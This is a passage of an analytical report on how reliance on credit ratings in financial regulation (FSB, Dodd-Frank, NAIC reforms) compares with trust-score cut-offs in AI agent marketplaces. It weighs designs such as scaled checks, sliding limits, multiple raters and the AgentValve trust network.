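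Accounting rules also affect which bonds insurers sell after a downgrade. Ellul, Jotikasthira, Lundblad and Wang reported in 2015 that life insurers, which could often still value downgraded mortgage securities at their original cost, tended to keep them. They raised capital by selling other bonds that had risen in value, so a downgrade can cause sales of bonds that no agency has downgraded. Property insurers more often had to recognise the loss and were more likely to sell the downgraded securities.

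### How concentrated the raters are now

The three agencies that the SEC recognised in 1975 still dominate, even after the reforms that followed the crisis. The US figures below are shares of ratings outstanding at the end of 2023, from the SEC (2025). The European figures are shares of 2024 revenue, from the *CRA Market Share Report* (2025) by ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator.

| Agency | United States | European Union |
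|---|---|---|
| Standard & Poor's | 49.96% | 50.42% |
| Moody's | 31.73% | 29.63% |
| Fitch | 12.46% | 11.82% |
| All three | 94.15% | 91.87% |

In 2007 the three largest agencies had 98.8% of US ratings. Ratings of government bonds, including those of thousands of towns and school districts, make up more than three quarters of the US total, and the three agencies issue almost all of them. Their share of all other ratings is about 79% by the SEC's counts. AM Best, a smaller specialist, leads in insurance with a third of the ratings.

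Smaller agencies have grown where a rating is needed mainly to satisfy a rule. Some ratings are private, meaning the agency shows them only to chosen investors. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) reports that these made up 42% of the securities filings that US insurance regulators reviewed in 2024, up from 25% a year earlier. Small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use. More raters now work in this market, but the public can't compare their ratings, and an issuer can still choose the most lenient rater.

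### Cut-offs in agent protocols

A trust-score cut-off in an agent platform can act much like a minimum credit rating in a regulation. If a wallet or marketplace blocks every provider that scores below 90, all the agents using it have the same cut-off, however much or little each has at stake. Cloudflare's built-in bot-score groups already work this way, and Google DeepMind's proposal to cancel access after a drop in reputation would add an automatic penalty.

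A platform can also create something like a regulatory licence. Suppose it admits only providers with a badge from one named scanner, and a provider would earn $5 a month from each of 1,000 agents there. The badge is worth up to $5,000 a month to that provider, even if it gives no information about quality. If the platform names a second scanner and accepts either badge, the two scanners may compete on leniency, as rating agencies appear to have done with CDOs. An application built on ERC-8004 could name a rater, although the standard itself does not.

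| | Ratings in financial rules | Cut-offs for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months between a downgrade and a sale or new capital | As soon as the next lookup |
| Switching to another source | Often needs a new law, contract or official approval | Can be one edited setting, if the platform allows it |
| Legal duty | Common for banks, brokers and insurers | None in general, though a platform can enforce its own rule |
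| Private checks | Costly, and a default may take years to appear | A trial job may cost $2 and give a result in minutes |

Agents are more dangerous because they act faster. Insurers in the forced-sale studies had weeks to look for buyers, and the European Central Bank had time to lower its minimum rating when collateral ran short. If 1,000 agents look up a wrong score in the same minute, nobody can suspend the rule before they act, unless a developer has built in a delay.

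Easy switching is of limited help because the people who rely on a default may not know it is there, as with the ORDB blocklist. But no law stops a developer who does notice it from changing it immediately, whereas an insurer can't choose its own capital charge.

The lack of a legal duty may be temporary. A federal registry of trusted agents, which Senator Warner has proposed, could become an official list like the SEC's if other rules later referred to it. The effect would depend on whether those rules required a listing or only allowed agents to consider it.

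The most promising difference between agents and bond investors is that agents can run cheap private checks. An agent can send a translation service a test page, but an investor can't find out whether a thirty-year bond is safe by lending the company a few dollars for ten minutes. Tests still cost too much for the smallest jobs, and a cheat can pass a small test before stealing from a larger job. For repeated work of real value, though, an agent can afford to test a service itself instead of relying on the score.

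Lower prices soften the effect of a downgrade more in finance than among AI agents. When insurers sell off a downgraded bond, a hedge fund with no rating rule can buy it cheaply, which limits the fall in its price. A downgraded provider can also cut its prices, but an agent that checks the score first will never see the discount. Second-tier companies were in the same position in 1991, when they offered more interest to funds that would no longer lend to them.

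## What happened when regulators removed rating references

After the mass downgrades of 2007 and 2008, governments set out to remove credit ratings from their rules. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the world's large economies, led the effort.

### The 2010 principles

The FSB's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) (CRA stands for credit rating agency) aimed to reduce the herding and cliff effects that come from hard-wired ratings. It also aimed to end *mechanistic reliance*, which means acting on a rating automatically, with no assessment of one's own. Its main requirements were these:

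- *Remove references safely.* Regulators should remove or replace references to ratings wherever possible, but only once they have an alternative that they can safely put in place. The most urgent references are those that make firms respond mechanically.
- *Assess risks in proportion to size.* Large, sophisticated banks should assess the credit risk of everything they hold. Smaller banks should understand the risks of their balance sheet as a whole, and assess any holding that could materially affect their results.
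- *Avoid automatic, large collateral calls.* Firms should not let a rating change automatically trigger a large demand for collateral. They should adjust collateral often, ideally every day, as market prices move.
- *Disclose reliance.* Firms should publish how they assess credit and how far they rely on ratings. Banks should also reveal what share of their portfolio they have not assessed themselves.

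Under the third of these, AIG would have handed over more collateral earlier, as the insured securities lost value, and would have had less to hand over all at once after its downgrade.

The FSB argued that official use of ratings had reduced firms' capacity to judge credit for themselves. This is plausible, since a bank gains little from paying an analyst to check a bond that its regulator already accepts, but the FSB's principles don't measure how much capacity was lost. The FSB didn't want firms to stop using ratings. It accepted that an agency can analyse a borrower once on behalf of many small investors, and that large investors can compare a rating with their own view.

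If firms had lost that capacity, removing ratings quickly would be dangerous. The FSB's *Roadmap and workshop for reducing reliance on CRA ratings* (2012) therefore planned rule changes that would give firms a reason to build up their own analysis. In parallel, regulators would promote and, where necessary, require better analysis. National authorities had until mid-2014 to propose alternatives, and firms had until the end of 2015 to adopt them.

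Removing references to ratings from rules could solve only part of the problem. De Pascalis (2016), in *Investors’ and Market Particiants’ Over-Reliance on External Credit Ratings*, distinguishes lax investors from ignorant ones. Lax investors could have assessed a bond themselves but treated the use of ratings in regulation as an official seal of approval. Ignorant investors, including many buyers of complex mortgage securities, lacked the information to make their own assessment. Removing ratings from rules may make lax investors work harder, but ignorant investors would still need data about the underlying loans.

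### The American and European routes

The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, three months before the FSB published its principles. Section 939A requires federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. The FSB's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2013) notes that this is stricter than the principles because it requires complete removal.

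In *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation*, a brief from the US Office of Financial Research, Soroushian (2016) sorts the replacements for rating references into definitions, regulators' own formulas and classifications by other parties.

| Replacement | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A bank may buy a bond if it judges that the issuer has "adequate capacity" to pay | Firms gain by overstating the quality of what they hold |
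| Formula | Capital for a slice of a loan pool depends on its position and on how many loans are at least 90 days overdue | Capital rises only after borrowers have missed payments |
| Outside classification | Country risk classes from the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, set capital for government debt | The classes measure a different risk from the agencies' ratings |

Regulators most often replaced rating references with definitions. Firms can still cite a rating as evidence that a bond meets the definition, but they have to justify doing so, and a supervisor can reject their reasons.

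Definitions also make it hard to separate good borrowers from slightly worse ones. Basel II put company debt into four risk classes, while the US version of its successor, Basel III, has only one. A downgrade from A− to BBB+ doubled the capital a bank needed for a loan under Basel II, but has no effect under the US rule. This avoids a sudden jump in required capital, but banks no longer save capital by lending to a safer company and may now prefer a riskier one that pays more interest.

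The European Union passed its third regulation on rating agencies in 2013. Article 5a requires financial firms to make their own credit assessments and not to rely solely or mechanistically on ratings. Article 5b required EU supervisors to remove references to ratings from their own guidelines if these could cause such reliance. Under Article 5c, the European Commission was to review EU law with the aim of deleting all regulatory references to ratings by 1 January 2020, if it had found and introduced suitable alternatives. That condition follows the FSB's first requirement, but it also meant the deadline could pass with the references still in place.

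Many other countries waited for the Basel Committee, which writes the international agreements on bank capital. The Committee proposed reducing the use of ratings, but by October 2015 it was preparing to allow them again, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Basel Likely to Allow for Use of Credit Ratings to Gauge Risk* (2015). The agreement it completed in 2017 lets countries choose between a method that uses ratings and one that doesn't.

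### The 2014 peer review

In May 2014, the FSB (2014) published a review of its members' progress. The United States and the EU had gone furthest. Very few of the other members' plans proposed an alternative standard of creditworthiness, though firms were due to adopt one by the end of 2015.

Almost all central banks still used ratings in some way, and private contracts, investment mandates and collateral agreements still referred to them. In an OECD survey that the review cites, every pension fund used ratings, and more than 90% had formal investment guidelines directing their use. Some supervisors had no power to change private collateral agreements.

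The review warned authorities against "the temptation to adopt a small number of alternative measures" in place of ratings, because these could produce the same herding. It gave the example of credit default swap prices. If a rule made every bank sell a bond once insuring it with a swap cost more than 3% a year, 3% would become a new cliff. The first sales could alarm the market and push other bonds over it.

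The FSB did not consider banks' own risk models sufficient either. The Basel Committee had found that capital requirements varied widely between banks, partly because banks and supervisors followed different practices. A bank that sets its own ratings also has a reason to make them generous.

Some institutions kept ratings but reduced their effect. The central banks of Canada, France and Korea used an average or second-best rating in some of their work, so one agency's downgrade was less likely to force a change. Other central banks treated a downgrade as a reason to examine the asset more closely. Russia's clearing house required a minimum rating when it accepted collateral, but didn't force anyone to dispose of an asset that later fell below it.

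### A new method for insurers' mortgage securities

Section 939A doesn't bind insurance regulators, because states regulate insurers in the United States. The states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which had begun its own experiment in 2009. Downgrades were about to quadruple the capital that insurers needed for their mortgage securities from its 2008 level. The NAIC stopped using ratings for these securities, except those with government backing, which already needed no capital. It hired PIMCO, a large asset manager, to estimate losses on securities backed by home loans. A year later it hired BlackRock, another asset manager, to do the same for commercial property loans.

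Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, explain how an estimate becomes a capital requirement:

1. The modeller estimates E, the share of its principal that a security will lose. Suppose E is 12%.
2. The security's "intrinsic price" is P = 1 − E, or 88 cents per dollar of face value.
3. The insurer compares P with B, the value per dollar at which the security stands in its accounts, and calculates (B − P) / B.
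4. Five cut-offs divide the results into six classes, each with its own capital charge. For a life insurer, the charge is 0.4% of the accounting value if the result is below 0.85%, 1.3% if it is between 0.85% and 2.95%, and so on up to 30%.

The table applies this method to three life insurers that each hold $10 million of the same security but carry it at different values. The last column assumes that the security has a B rating.

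| Value in the insurer's accounts | (B − P) / B | Capital under the new method | Capital if the rating still set the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 12% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $9 million | 2.2% | $117,000 | $900,000 |
| $8.5 million | Below zero | $34,000 | $850,000 |

Under the old method, if an agency downgraded the security, all three insurers would move into a new class on the same day. The new method uses a single loss estimate, but the class also depends on each insurer's accounting value. Because those values differ, a small change in the estimate may move only one insurer into a new class. This is like giving agents that rely on the same score different cut-offs.

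However, the method has a serious flaw, because capital should protect an insurer against losses that are worse than expected, and this formula covers only expected losses that the insurer hasn't yet written off. The third insurer in the table has already written off $1.5 million, which is more than the $1.2 million it expects to lose. If the loss turns out to be $3 million, it will have to cover another $1.5 million, but the rule requires it to hold only $34,000 in capital.

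### How insurers responded

Becker and colleagues estimate that by 2010 the new method had lowered insurers' capital requirements by more than $18 billion. *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2021) reaches a similar figure, reported as $17.6 billion in Ellul's *Paper Spotlight*. By 2015, the capital required for these securities was about 92% lower than it would have been under ratings.

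After the reform, insurers became less likely to sell mortgage securities that had been downgraded. When a security fell from investment grade to junk, the likelihood that a life insurer would sell it dropped by 2.2 percentage points, about a sixth of the average sale rate. There was no such change for downgraded corporate bonds, whose capital charges still depended on ratings. Both kinds of bond went through the same crisis, so the difference is good evidence that the capital rules had caused some of the earlier sales.

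Insurers' mortgage holdings also became riskier. Junk rose from 22% of these holdings in 2009 to 34% in 2015, while its share of insurers' other bonds stayed at about 5%. Most of the rise came from old securities that insurers kept. Insurers also bought a larger share of newly issued junk mortgage securities, but too few were issued to add much risk to the industry.

Hanley and Nikolova found that insurers also sold fewer corporate bonds just to realise a gain, so downgrades of mortgage securities had less effect on other bonds. But they also found that insurers raised less outside capital, and that the average rating of the mortgage securities insurers bought fell. Ellul adds that insurers whose portfolios had done worst in the crisis were more likely to buy low-rated mortgage securities.

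These studies don't show that loss estimates are inherently worse than ratings. The NAIC changed the source of the risk measure and the capital formula at the same time, and the formula, which gives insurers credit for past write-offs, probably accounts for much of the capital relief. The modellers' intrinsic prices followed market prices fairly closely, with correlations of about 0.8. They were somewhat higher on average, at 86 cents on the dollar compared with 81, partly because the modellers ignored lost interest payments.

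Some relief may also have been justified. Ospina and Uhlig's figures suggest that many downgrades exaggerated the losses to come, and forced sales in 2009 would have pushed prices down further. But Becker and colleagues point out that regulators could have prevented those sales without lowering capital requirements for securities that insurers bought years later. Large life insurers benefited most, which is consistent with the industry having influenced its regulators but doesn't prove that it did.

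The new cut-offs also triggered sales. When a mortgage security crossed into a class with a higher charge, life insurers became 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell some of it. Property insurers reacted at only one of the five cut-offs.

In August 2015, the NAIC chose BlackRock to model both kinds of mortgage security. Insurers that had depended mainly on three rating agencies now depended on one modeller, so a mistake in BlackRock's assumptions about house prices could distort the capital of every insurer with such securities. In the terms this report uses for AI agents, the reform replaced a partial monoculture with a complete one. However, it removed one of the agencies' conflicts of interest, because the NAIC, rather than the issuer, hires the modeller. State regulators also choose the economic scenarios that the modeller uses. BlackRock and PIMCO could still have favoured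 securities that they owned or traded, but Becker and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none.

### Finer classes and private ratings

For most of insurers' other bonds, the NAIC kept ratings but replaced its six classes with twenty in 2021. Life insurers had previously faced the same 0.39% capital charge on every bond from AAA to A−, so they could choose the riskiest of these without having to hold more capital. The new charges are 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A−.

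The finer scale made a favourable rating more valuable within the old classes, and insurers turned to private ratings to get one. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that privately rated bonds rose from about 5% of life insurers' bond holdings at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024. The insurers with the largest increases in capital requirements under the reform bought more of these bonds, especially if they had little capital to spare.

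The private ratings appear to be inflated. When a company had both privately and publicly rated bonds in the same quarter, the privately rated ones had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower, after allowing for differences in contract terms. Privately rated bonds also paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Part of the extra interest may compensate investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, but one would not expect private bonds to pay more if they were safer.

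The insurers most affected by the 2021 reform moved into higher-rated bonds, but adjusting for the inflated ratings removes about half of the apparent improvement in safety. The reform was only one cause of the growth in private ratings. Gschossmann and colleagues attribute $33.3 billion of extra demand to it, about 8% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers held at the end of 2024.

The NAIC acknowledges in an issue brief that any rating agency the SEC recognises can apply to supply ratings for insurers' capital rules, and that regulators have relied on these agencies "with no oversight". The NAIC is developing a way to vet them. Since January 2024, most private ratings have needed a written explanation, according to the NAIC's minutes.

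In August 2024, an NAIC committee gave its investment office the power to override a rating that the office considers too optimistic, as Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Adopts New Procedures Allowing Discretion on Rated Securities* reports. The power was due to take effect in January 2026. KBRA's *Private Credit*, from a rating agency with an interest in the outcome, notes that this date slipped, but the system was operational by summer 2026, according to the NAIC's minutes. A rating still sets the capital charge unless the office overrides it.

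Regulators have also turned to collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which divide pools of company loans into tranches. They had planned to start modelling CLOs themselves, but the NAIC (2025) moved the start to 2026. In August 2026, they adopted new capital charges for CLOs and similar products, effective at the end of the year (Henderson, Tam and colleagues, *NAIC Report 2026 Summer National Meeting*, 2026). They also asked for comments on changing how ratings determine the treatment of CLOs.

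The argument continued through the autumn. *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that nearly half of life insurers' bonds are now privately placed, meaning the issuer sold them directly to a few investors. Many of these still have public ratings. In September, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance. The NAIC was meanwhile defending its supervision of private credit to Senator Elizabeth Warren (*Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, Claims Journal, 2026). By late October, life insurers were opposing a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities, according to *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (St. Clair, 2026).

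### Which reforms changed behaviour

Insurers' behaviour changed most clearly when a downgrade no longer raised their capital charges. They then kept mortgage securities they would otherwise have been more likely to sell. The finer classes introduced in 2021 also changed behaviour, but partly by leading insurers to use agencies whose ratings the public can't see.

There is much less evidence that removing ratings from rules made firms better at judging credit. The 2014 review examined laws, plans and supervisory practices, but didn't test whether banks' own assessments had become more accurate. A US bank can meet the new definition of a sound bond by doing the analysis the FSB hoped for, or by citing a rating and adding a short justification. The reforms also left most private mandates alone, so a pension fund could be legally free to keep a downgraded bond but still have to sell it under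 its own guidelines. The FSB's web page on the subject, *Reducing Reliance on Credit Ratings*, lists no key document later than the 2014 review.

Some of the replacements are more uniform than ratings were. Three agencies could disagree about a slice of a loan pool, and a bank or its supervisor could learn from the disagreement. Two US banks that put the same loan data into the same regulatory formula get the same answer, so if the formula understates the risk, both will hold too little capital.

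## Designs that reduce dependence on one signal

The financial reforms suggest that removing a rating helps little if everyone then adopts the same substitute. Another approach is to change how agents use scores, so that a wrong or falling score does less damage. Researchers have tested few such designs for AI agents, so most estimates of their drawbacks must rely on invented figures, as in the running example.

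### Checks that grow with the sum at stake

An agent that tests a provider itself is less exposed to a mistake in the shared score. Let q be the share of approved providers that are dishonest, a the share of those that the test catches, c the cost of the test and L the amount at risk. Testing pays when

q × a × L > c.

Suppose 2% of approved providers are dishonest and a $2 test catches 95% of them. The test is worth buying when more than about $105 is at risk. An agent with $1,000 at risk avoids an average loss of $19 by spending $2. An agent with $100 at risk avoids an average loss of $1.90, so it is 10 cents better off on average if it relies on the score alone.

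If all 1,000 agents hire the same approved provider without testing it, they lose $2,000 on average, and $100,000 if it is dishonest. If they all test it independently, they spend $2,000 on tests and lose another $100 on average, but a dishonest provider takes only $5,000, from about 50 of them. Testing costs the population an extra $100 on average, or 10 cents per agent, and avoids a 1 in 50 chance that every agent is robbed at once, but no single agent has a reason to pay its share.

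This works only if the tests are independent, so the agents can't all ask the same language model to judge the trial job. Tests also won't stop an agent that passes the small ones and waits for a bigger job to cheat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, calls this "last-mile betrayal".

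Small operators can't assess every provider, and for a 50-cent job, the test in this example is worth only about one cent. But a small operator can limit how much it has outstanding with any one provider, or pay in stages. If an agent splits a $100 job into ten parts and inspects each before paying for the next, it can lose only $10 at a time. This requires nine extra inspections and doesn't work for jobs whose quality it can judge only at the end.

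Too much checking also has a downside, which Chen (2026) measured in *Trust Between AI Agents* using a survival game. Four agents have to assemble a four-part password, and each knows one part. Checking a teammate's part costs a coin. An agent that announces a wrong password dies, and if nobody announces one, the game eliminates an agent at random. Chen tested six language models, each playing three of the agents alongside a scripted fourth.

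When the scripted teammate was always right, the four more capable models learned to check much less than the same models without memory. With memory, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7. Gemini had the worst score in every scenario where the teammate sometimes failed, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check everything is not a safety policy. But because the game penalizes hesitation, it probably overstates the harm of checking for an agent that has time to wait a day.

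The experiment also gives a reason not to let the model decide how much to check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at a teammate that had failed twice in a row, but only 24% at one whose two failures were far apart, about the same as with no history. An agent that spaced out its frauds might therefore escape extra scrutiny. A fixed rule based on the sum at stake would not have this weakness.

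### Sliding limits and slower exits

Instead of using a cut-off, an agent can let the amount it risks rise and fall with the score. For example, it could set its limit at

$100 × (s − 70) / 30

for scores between 70 and 100, and at zero below that. The table returns to the provider whose score falls from 91 to 89, and shows how much work all 1,000 agents together will prepay.

| Rule that every agent follows | Total at 91 | Total at 89 |
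|---|---|---|
| $100 if the score is at least 90, otherwise nothing | $100,000 | $0 |
| Limit slides from $0 at 70 to $100 at 100 | $70,000 | $63,333 |
| Limit slides from $0 at 90 to $100 at 100 | $10,000 | $0 |

With the first sliding limit, the provider loses about 10% of its trade, the same as when agents spread their cut-offs evenly from 70 to 100. But the sliding limit requires no coordination, because trade doesn't drop suddenly even if every agent copies the same formula.

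The drawback is that agents keep dealing with providers they would be better off avoiding. An agent that stands to gain $10 for every $90 at risk breaks even at a score of 90. At 89, a job at its limit of $63 has an expected loss of about 70 cents. The limit in the last row avoids this by reaching zero at the break-even score. A provider in decline still has no business left at 90, but it loses $10,000 of work with each point on the way down, so it has plenty of warning. This limit also reduces trade with good providers. One that scores 95 gets $50,000 of work instead of $100,000.

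Sliding limits also work only when jobs differ in size. If every agent wants the same $65 subscription, the first sliding limit allows the purchase at a score of 89.5 or above and forbids it below, so it acts as a cut-off. Sliding limits also don't work for things an agent can't share in part, such as a password.

Agents can also wait before acting on a fall in a trust score. Cloudflare's false scores lasted about three hours and Google's warnings about 40 minutes for each user, so a four-hour wait would have outlasted both. But waiting leaves agents exposed to real fraud. If each of the 1,000 agents prepays $10 an hour to a provider that has started stealing, they lose $40,000 in four hours. If they cut new work by 90% at once and decide about the rest after four hours, they lose $4,000, and an honest provider loses less than half a day's income.

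An agent that waits alone risks being a failing provider's last customer, so a marketplace has good reason to impose the delay on everyone. Reid and colleagues accordingly list mandatory transaction delays among the measures for whoever runs a shared environment, not for individual participants.

Agents can also use separate entry and exit levels, hiring a provider only at 92 or above and dropping it only below 88. The provider that falls from 91 to 89 then keeps its customers. This also reduces flicker, so the provider in the earlier example would change status about once every 44 hours instead of about 12 times a day. But all the agents will still leave together once the score drops below 88. An honest provider that drops out must also raise its score further, to 92, before it gets any work.

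### Several raters and how to combine them

If agents consult several raters, one rater's mistake need not fool everybody, provided that the raters' mistakes are different. An operator, or a marketplace acting for many operators, can test this with providers whose quality it already knows. Suppose it creates 400 dishonest test providers and each of two raters wrongly passes 20 of them, or 5%. If the raters err independently, both should pass about one of the same providers. If they both pass nine, the correlation between their errors is

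(0.0225 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 = 0.42,

where 0.0225 is the share that both pass, 0.0025 is the share expected by chance and 0.0475 is 5% × 95%. By the formula for equivalent independent votes, the two are worth 1.4 independent raters. The test is expensive because someone has to build convincing fakes, and a cheat may use tricks that the fakes don't. With only 400 of them, it also can't reliably tell a small correlation from none.

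Giving raters separate data to make them independent doesn't fix the failures that Cohen and colleagues trace to unrepresentative samples. In the earlier example, one type of honest provider makes up 1 in 100. If there are 200 records, a single rater that uses them all has a 13% chance of having no example of that type. If two raters get 100 records each, the chance that neither has an example is still 13%, and each rater's own chance of missing the type rises to 37%.

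The operator also needs a rule for when raters disagree. The table assumes three raters that each independently misjudge a provider 5% of the time. The first two result columns show what happens to the combined score if one rater breaks down or takes a bribe.

| Rule | Scores of 95, 95 and a faulty 0 | Scores of 40, 40 and a bought 100 | Bad provider passes | Good provider refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
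| Lowest | 0 | 40 | 0.01% | 14% |
| Highest | 95 | 100 | 14% | 0.01% |
| Average | 63 | 60 | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores |
| Median | 95 | 40 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The median score does best overall because no single rater can control it. The lowest score suits irreversible decisions, such as handing over a password, but it passes every false downgrade on to the agents. In Manso's model, it also pushes raters towards harsh standards. Using the highest score encourages providers to seek out the weakest rater. With an average, one broken rater can pull a good provider's score below most cut-offs.

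But if two of the three raters secretly use the same data and method, the median always matches their rating, and the error rate goes back to 5%. Seeking variety can also bring in worse raters. Replacing one of the three with a rater that errs 20% of the time raises the panel's error rate from 0.7% to 2.2%, which is still better than one good rater alone. With two such raters, the error rate is 5.6%, and the agents would do better to rely on the good rater alone.

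Instead of all using the median of three ratings, the agents could split into thirds, each relying on a different rater. Under either design, a bad provider has a 0.7% chance of fooling at least two raters. When that happens, splitting the agents usually limits the loss to two thirds of them, but it also lets through many smaller frauds that fool only one rater and that the median would have stopped. Using the median costs three times as much in fees.

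### AgentValve: trust along payment paths

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces the public score with a network of limited trust between agents. Each link represents how much one agent will risk on another. A payment goes through only if there is enough unused trust along a path from the buyer to the provider.

In one of their examples, A and C are honest, and B is a cheat with four false identities. (The dollar amounts are added here.)

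| Link | Trust extended |
|---|---|
| A to B | $10 |
| C to B | $10 |
| B to each of B1, B2, B3 and B4 | $1,000 |

1. C wants to pay B3 $8. The path runs from C to B to B3, and both links have room. A program on the blockchain transfers the money and reserves $8 on each link.
2. C then tries to pay B4 $5. Its link to B has only $2 free, so the payment fails.
3. C reports on the first job. If it is satisfied, the program frees the $8 and adds $8 to C's direct trust in B3. If C reports a failure, the $8 of trust disappears from both links for good. If C says nothing before a deadline, the program just frees the $8.

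Any payment from an honest agent to one of B's identities has to cross one of the two $10 links, so the honest agents' total exposure to B is at most $20 at any time. This bound holds even if B creates 10,000 more identities and lets them trust one another without limit. Zhang and colleagues call this *cut-bounded exposure* because the two links form a "cut" that separates honest agents from the cheat.

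A set of trusted nodes, which Zhang and colleagues call TrustRoots, extends the first trust in the system. A new provider can pay a non-refundable fee and receive the same amount of trust from a root, so a cheat has to spend $10 for the chance to steal $10. The proof assumes that every root is honest. A compromised root could extend trust to cheats on everyone's behalf, so some of the dependence on a single rater shifts to the roots.

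AgentValve also limits the damage from false complaints. A malicious buyer can destroy trust between honest agents by reporting failures on jobs that went well, but it must first earn trust by paying honest providers. If paths can have at most six links, the buyer can destroy at most $5 of trust for each dollar it pays them.

In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, exposure stayed at the fixed bound. Under two simple public scores, one based on the number of good reviews and the other on their value, exposure grew in proportion to the number of false identities. The drawback of the bounded design is that many honest payments also fail. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments on a network built from real Ethereum transfers between owners of registered agents, and 100 on denser artificial networks.

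| | Network from Ethereum transfers | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,055 | 8,192 |
| Average links from each participant | 1.5 | 6 |
| Payments that succeed with paths of up to 6 links | 41% | 85% |
| Payments that succeed with paths of up to 10 links | 50% | 100% |

On the Ethereum network, 44% of the payments would have failed no matter how long the paths were allowed to be, because the links could not carry enough. This figure understates the problem because the tests used only pairs of participants with a path between them, which make up fewer than 2% of all pairs. It also relies on counting every past transfer as a satisfactory job.

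The real network depends heavily on a few links. Removing the most important one cut off 12% of the pairs that could reach each other, and removing five cut off 30%. On the artificial networks, removing about 1% of the links, starting with the most important, cut off at most 2.3% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues think the real network is weak because the market is young. Until the market grows, a few well-connected agents could matter as much as a popular rater.

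Approving an ordinary payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, about three times as much as a plain transfer. This is a small share of a $100 job but 8% to 42% of a 50-cent one. An attacker can also make payments and never report on them. Until the deadline passes, this ties up trust that honest buyers need.

The bound limits losses at any one moment, not total losses over time. A cheat that does ten $8 jobs well adds $80 to the trust that honest agents extend to it, and can then steal more. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the trust they risked becomes available again, and the cheat can repeat the fraud. AgentValve therefore protects well against false identities, but only partly against a provider that earns trust honestly and then cheats.

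### Credentials for particular jobs

A single score also concentrates risk because agents use it for unrelated decisions. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each provider a portfolio of signed credentials. An agent that needs a contract translated would look for a credential in legal translation from an issuer it respects, and ignore the provider's record in writing code. If the issuer of the legal credential makes a mistake, agents that want code written are unaffected. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) likewise argues that a single trust score can't represent every way trust fails.

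Separate credentials also make it harder for a provider to manipulate its reputation by accepting only easy jobs. That tactic can raise a general score, but a record of translating menus won't earn the provider a credential for translating contracts.

A portfolio of credentials for separate skills requires more evidence than a single score. Ten reviews spread over five skills leave two for each, and most rated agents today have had only one reviewer. The portfolio could also become a monoculture if most agents accept credentials from only one consortium.

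Tomašev and colleagues combine credentials with *graduated authority*, in which an agent's powers grow with its reputation. An agent with little reputation faces mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation works with little intervention. In sensitive areas such as healthcare, even a well-regarded agent gets access only for the current task, and sometimes needs a person's approval. If it delegates part of the task to another agent, it can pass on only the permissions that part needs. These rules limit the harm from a wrong score, whatever caused the error.

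Raising authority in steps makes the loss at each threshold smaller than with a single cutoff, but a slight drop in score can still cause a large loss. Suppose a platform caps transactions at $10 for scores of 70 to 79, $30 for 80 to 89 and $100 for 90 and above. A provider that falls from 91 to 89 then loses 70% of its allowance from every customer. A cap that rises gradually with the score would avoid this. The proposal to cancel access throughout a chain of delegation after a sudden fall in reputation has the same problem, more severely. A safer version would refuse new permissions after the fall and let current jobs finish, unless other evidence showed that someone had taken over the agent.

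Deposits can also make agents less reliant on reputation. In another part of the proposal, the provider puts money into escrow before starting work. The client can challenge the result within a fixed period by depositing the same amount, and a panel decides who is right. A $100 deposit on a $100 job protects a client that knows nothing about the provider. But this scheme ties up the provider's money, excludes honest newcomers without savings, and makes everyone depend on the panel. Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested any of their framework in a market.

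### When a score is missing or looks wrong

The Cloudflare and ORDB failures did damage because nobody had specified how the relying software should handle a score that made no sense. An operator can decide this in advance, and the following responses are one possible set.

| What the agent finds | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No scores for anyone | The rater is out of order | Use the last good scores, with limits that shrink each day |
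| No score for a provider that used to have one | Removal or a change of identity | Stop new prepayments and ask another rater |
| No score for a provider that never had one | A newcomer, or a cheat with a new name | Offer a small trial job or require a deposit |
| Many scores fall at once | A fault at the rater | Keep the old scores briefly and compare with another rater |
| One score falls sharply | Real trouble or a false downgrade | Cut the limit and run a private check |

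Reducing prepayment limits during an outage matters because a dishonest provider that expects a downgrade could attack the rater to keep its old score. If an agent normally prepays up to $100 a day and halves its limit each day of the outage, it risks at most another $100 in total, however long the outage lasts.

An agent has to watch more than one provider to recognise a fault at the rater. Suppose it follows 50, and each has a 1% chance of falling below the cut-off on any day. If the falls are independent, the chance that ten happen on the same day is less than one in a billion. If ten do fall together, a fault at the rater is the likely explanation, unless the providers share something else, such as a hosting company that has just failed.

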